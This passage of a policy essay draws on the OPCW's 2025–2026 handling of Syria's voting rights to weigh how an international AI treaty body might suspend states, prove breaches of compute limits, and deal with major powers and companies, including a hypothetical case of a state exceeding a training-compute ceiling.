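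The suspension may at least have given the new government an extra reason to cooperate. Syria clearly wanted its rights back, and from October 2025 the OPCW's members linked restoring them to progress. The OPCW received Syria's amended declaration 24 days before the Council restored the rights, which fits this explanation. But the declaration also came soon after the weapons discoveries of May 2026, and the Convention required Syria to declare those weapons regardless of the suspension.

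The order of events suggests that regaining its vote was not a major reason for Syria's cooperation. The new government promised full cooperation in February 2025 and admitted inspectors in March, months before the Council raised the possibility of reinstatement. It also had larger incentives to cooperate. An opinion article published in June 2026 by the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) argues that Syria cooperated to present itself as a responsible partner, with the aim of easing sanctions, financing reconstruction and restoring its international standing. The day before the Council's decision, President Trump said he would take Syria off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Removal from that list was probably worth more to the Syrian government than its vote at the OPCW.

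Syria kept cooperating after it regained its vote in July 2026, which suggests that the vote was not its main reason for cooperating. Destruction began in August and was continuing in late November. This evidence is limited, though, because less than five months had passed and Syria still needed foreign money and goodwill.

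## Whether an international AI body could use the same sanction

### How AI-governance writers use the Syrian case

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements to find lessons for an AI agreement, and uses Syria as its example of deadlock. According to the paper, the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, can "only report violations" to the UN Security Council. This understates what the OPCW can do alone, since the paper also records that it suspended Syria's rights. The claim does hold for binding sanctions, which Russia could veto in the Security Council.

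The description of the situation in Syria as "largely unresolved" was accurate in 2024 but is now out of date. Since then Assad has fallen and the OPCW has restored Syria's rights. The Security Council did not break its deadlock, but the change of government made it matter much less. An AI body could hardly plan on a similar change.

The Security Council route sometimes works. Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA reported Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, though the United States left the deal three years later. This route works only if no permanent member protects the accused state. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members and could veto any measure against themselves.

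The paper ends with the question of what an AI body should be able to do on its own, and how far it should rely on the Security Council and on individual members. One possible answer is to follow the Convention, under which the OPCW suspends rights itself and leaves binding sanctions to the Security Council.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, put much more weight on preventing a breach than on punishing one. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global system of controls on the computing power used to train AI, and name the OPCW among their models. Chips might have built-in limits or need a licence to run, and a global register would track who holds them. They compare this to withholding tax from wages before employees receive them. They also want penalties after a breach, such as seizing chips or fining data centres, but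 they concede that some of the hardware is not ready and do not assume that governments are willing.

Neither proposal has much existing enforcement to build on. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues described international coordination on AI as defining risks and setting voluntary standards, which states can ignore without penalty. In 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues found the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI "largely unregulated".

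### The case for and against copying it

An AI treaty could copy several features of the suspension: no state could veto it, Syria received a warning and a deadline first, and the OPCW could reverse it. Syria also remained bound by its obligations while suspended. This would matter at least as much for AI, because a state expelled from an AI agreement would no longer be bound by the agreement's limits on training.

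Taking away a vote can also protect an organisation, even if the violator does not care about losing it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decides everything by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has used its membership to impede updates to the group's control lists, and other members have had to adopt controls outside the group. They cannot remove Russia, because the group has no procedure for expulsion and some members would object.

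An AI body would have to update its computing limits often, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. If it made these updates by consensus, a violator could block changes to the rules it was breaking, and suspending its vote would immediately prevent that. The body would have to exempt suspension from the consensus rule, or the violator could block that too. Syria had much less power to obstruct the OPCW, where it held one vote among 193.

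The main argument against copying the sanction is that it did not get Assad's government to give up its hidden weapons. A government that expected an advanced AI system to bring it a lasting military or economic lead would have even less reason to give in.

The breach would also be harder to undo. Inspectors can watch a state destroy bombs, as they did in Syria in August 2026. A trained model is a file, and a government that deleted it in front of inspectors could keep a copy elsewhere.

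A major power might respond to pressure by leaving. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia was not complying with New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation the next month. President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason, so the accusation may have had little influence on the decision. Inspections had already stopped, and they did not resume.

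### Proving a breach

An AI treaty could avoid the OPCW's dispute over attribution by giving its inspectors the power from the start to name a violator in any member state, and by setting the standard of proof.

An AI body's investigators would in some ways have an easier job than the IIT's. A data centre stays where it is, and a chip register and identity checks on customers would help to show who had used it. Wasil and colleagues mention proposals for hardware that automatically alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code or networking.

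In other ways, a breach would be harder to prove under an AI treaty. Sarin on a battlefield is evidence that somebody has broken the Convention, whereas large-scale computing is lawful up to the limit. A developer could split one training run across several sites, or claim that the chips were being used to serve customers. Inspectors would need the computing records, and the accused state might control access to them. The treaty would therefore have to make refusing to hand over the records a breach in itself.

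The standard of proof could vary with the penalty. The IIT's "reasonable grounds" standard would be easier to defend for briefly halting one training run than for cutting off a country's supply of chips.

### Rights worth losing

A vote in an AI body might matter more than Syria's vote in the OPCW did, especially if the body set limits that affected every member's industry. Wasil and colleagues suggest that leading AI nations could have permanent seats or extra decision-making power. They note that the OPCW already reserves some Council seats for the states with the most advanced chemical industries in each region. A leading power would then have more to lose from suspension, but also more power to defeat it.

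Losing access to chips would put much more pressure on a country that imports them than losing its vote would. It would put little pressure on a country that makes its own, and a country with a large stock could go on using it unless the chips needed regularly renewed licences to keep working. The OPCW can only recommend trade restrictions, but an AI treaty would need its members to promise in advance to stop supplying a suspended state.

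Access to other countries' models would be a smaller loss, since a state that had just trained an illegally large model would have its own. Withholding shared benefits would have a similar weakness. The OPCW helps its members with the peaceful use of chemistry and trains specialists in chemical safety, and an AI body could offer comparable help. But the countries that valued this most would probably be those without a large AI industry, which are also the least able to train a model above the limit. There is also a good case for never suspending help with safety, because a state breaking the rules on dangerous AI may need it most.

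### Speed

Al Ramiah and colleagues report that regulatory proposals often use a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for training a model and a capacity of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster of chips. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A real run might take a few days, because training does not use the chips' full capacity. By comparison, Syria's suspension came more than four years after the first Ltamenah attack.

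A body with stronger powers and more frequent meetings could act years faster than the OPCW did, but even a two-week deadline would be longer than the training run. Only controls applied before or during training could stop the run. A suspension would come afterwards and could serve to discourage the next run or get the state to accept inspections.

### Leading powers and companies

Russia is a better guide than Syria to how the OPCW treats a major power, because Syria was a weak state with a powerful ally. The United States has determined that Russian forces used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. Many of the accusations concern riot control agents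 such as CS, a tear gas, which the Convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine and has sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

In July 2025, *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Washington think tank FDD, proposed that the OPCW treat Russia as it had treated Syria. The Council would give Russia 90 days to demonstrate compliance or lose its voting rights. The OPCW has not suspended Russia, which was still able to stand for election to the Council in November 2026.

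The case against Russia has stalled over attribution. FDD wrote that the OPCW had confirmed Russia's use of riot control agents. *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, an article from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a narrower finding from November 2024, that a riot control agent was present in trenches in Ukraine, which does not establish who used it.

The IIT's mandate covers only Syria, and Ukraine has called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. In November 2026 the Secretariat circulated a report on a CS attack near the village of Illinka in September 2024, but Ukraine had investigated the attack itself, according to Укрінформ's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*.

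An ultimatum to Russia would also have to demand something the Secretariat could check as easily as it checked Syria's declarations. Russia can lawfully hold tear gas for its police, so a declaration of its stocks would not show whether soldiers had used the gas at the front.

Russia has repeatedly lost elections to the Council. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists Russia among five candidates for three Eastern European seats, which Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine won in a secret ballot. Russia lost again on 24 November 2026, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. Ukraine's foreign minister, who gave these figures, called it Russia's fourth failure in a row (Укрінформ's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026)).

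These defeats have kept Russia off the Council without formally attributing chemical attacks to it, setting a deadline or imposing conditions for its return. There is little sign they have changed its conduct. Ukraine's count of chemical attacks was 9,905 in mid-2025 and has since passed 14,000, though these figures come from one side in the war. An AI body that gave leading powers permanent seats could not impose this informal penalty on them.

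After the 2026 vote, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats (Теляшев (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). That is enough to block a Council decision but only about half the votes needed to pass one, so the bloc he described could not issue an ultimatum without the support of many other states.

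Companies present a separate difficulty, because they train many of the most advanced models and would not be members of a body of states. The Convention requires each member to pass laws that bind the people and firms under its control, and an AI treaty could do the same. The body could then set a deadline, as the OPCW did, for a government to stop a company's training run and hand over the records, and penalise the state only if it failed to act.

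A company could still rent chips abroad. The treaty would have to specify whether the duty fell on the country with the data centre, the company's home country or both. The licences and customer checks that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would restrict the company more directly, by preventing it from getting or running the chips.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI treaty copies the OPCW's organs and voting rules and bans using more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A real treaty might need a higher limit, since companies have already trained models above this one. Country A is a fictional leading AI power that makes its own chips. On 1 January 2027, a company there passes the limit while training a model on a cluster that performs 10²⁰ calculations per second. If the case takes as long as Syria's did, it runs as follows.

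| Step | Date | Further models of that size the cluster could have trained |
|---|---|---|
| Company passes the limit | 1 January 2027 | 0 |
| Inspectors name Country A | 16 January 2030 | 960 |
| Council sets a deadline | 18 April 2030 | 1,039 |
| Staff report that A missed it | 24 July 2030 | 1,123 |
| Conference votes | 29 January 2031 | 1,286 |

The last column assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity throughout, so its figures are upper limits. The company might also put the same computing into a few much larger models.

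The case first stalls over evidence. Country A says that the company trained several smaller models, and refuses visas to the inspectors. Tamper-resistant records in the chips would help if the treaty let inspectors read them remotely and treated any interference as a breach. These changes could shorten the investigation from three years to perhaps a few weeks. But if the later steps took as long as they did in Syria's case, the vote would still come more than a year after the finding.

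The request to Syria got 29 votes in the Council, one more than it needed. If two of those 29 members depended on Country A for chips and abstained, the request to Country A would fail and the case would end there. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the technical staff to issue the request once they found a run above the limit in the records. Members would have to agree on what counts as a run, which would be difficult, but they would do so before they knew whom the rule would hurt.

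Suppose Country A receives the request anyway and has 90 days to declare the cluster, stop the run and admit inspectors. The company finishes its model in the meantime, and Country A complies fully on day 89. Under a literal reading of the OPCW's rule, the Conference can no longer suspend Country A's rights, and the country keeps the model. The treaty would need a penalty for missing the deadline and another for the breach itself, such as a lower computing limit for Country A over the next few years.

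If Country A misses the deadline, the Conference votes. The suspension of Syria passed by 87 votes to 15. If Country A had as many supporters as Russia had in November 2026, and all 46 voted no, the same 87 votes would be 65% of the total, and the motion would fall five votes short of the two-thirds majority it needs.

Under OPCW rules, according to Wasil and colleagues, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could likewise make a penalty take effect automatically unless three-quarters of its council objected. On a 41-member council, 11 members could then keep the penalty in place. Country A would find it very hard to gather enough allies to escape, but a small group could also keep up a penalty that was mistaken or malicious. This rule would be safer for a short halt to chip deliveries, with a full vote to follow,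 than for a suspension with no end date.

If the Conference suspends Country A's rights, Country A loses its votes and offices but little else. It still has the model, the cluster and its own chip factories. Other members could stop selling it the equipment and materials that its factories need, if they had promised to do so when they joined. If Country A could make the equipment and materials itself, the body would have no strong way left to pressure it, and further pressure would depend on what individual governments were willing to do.
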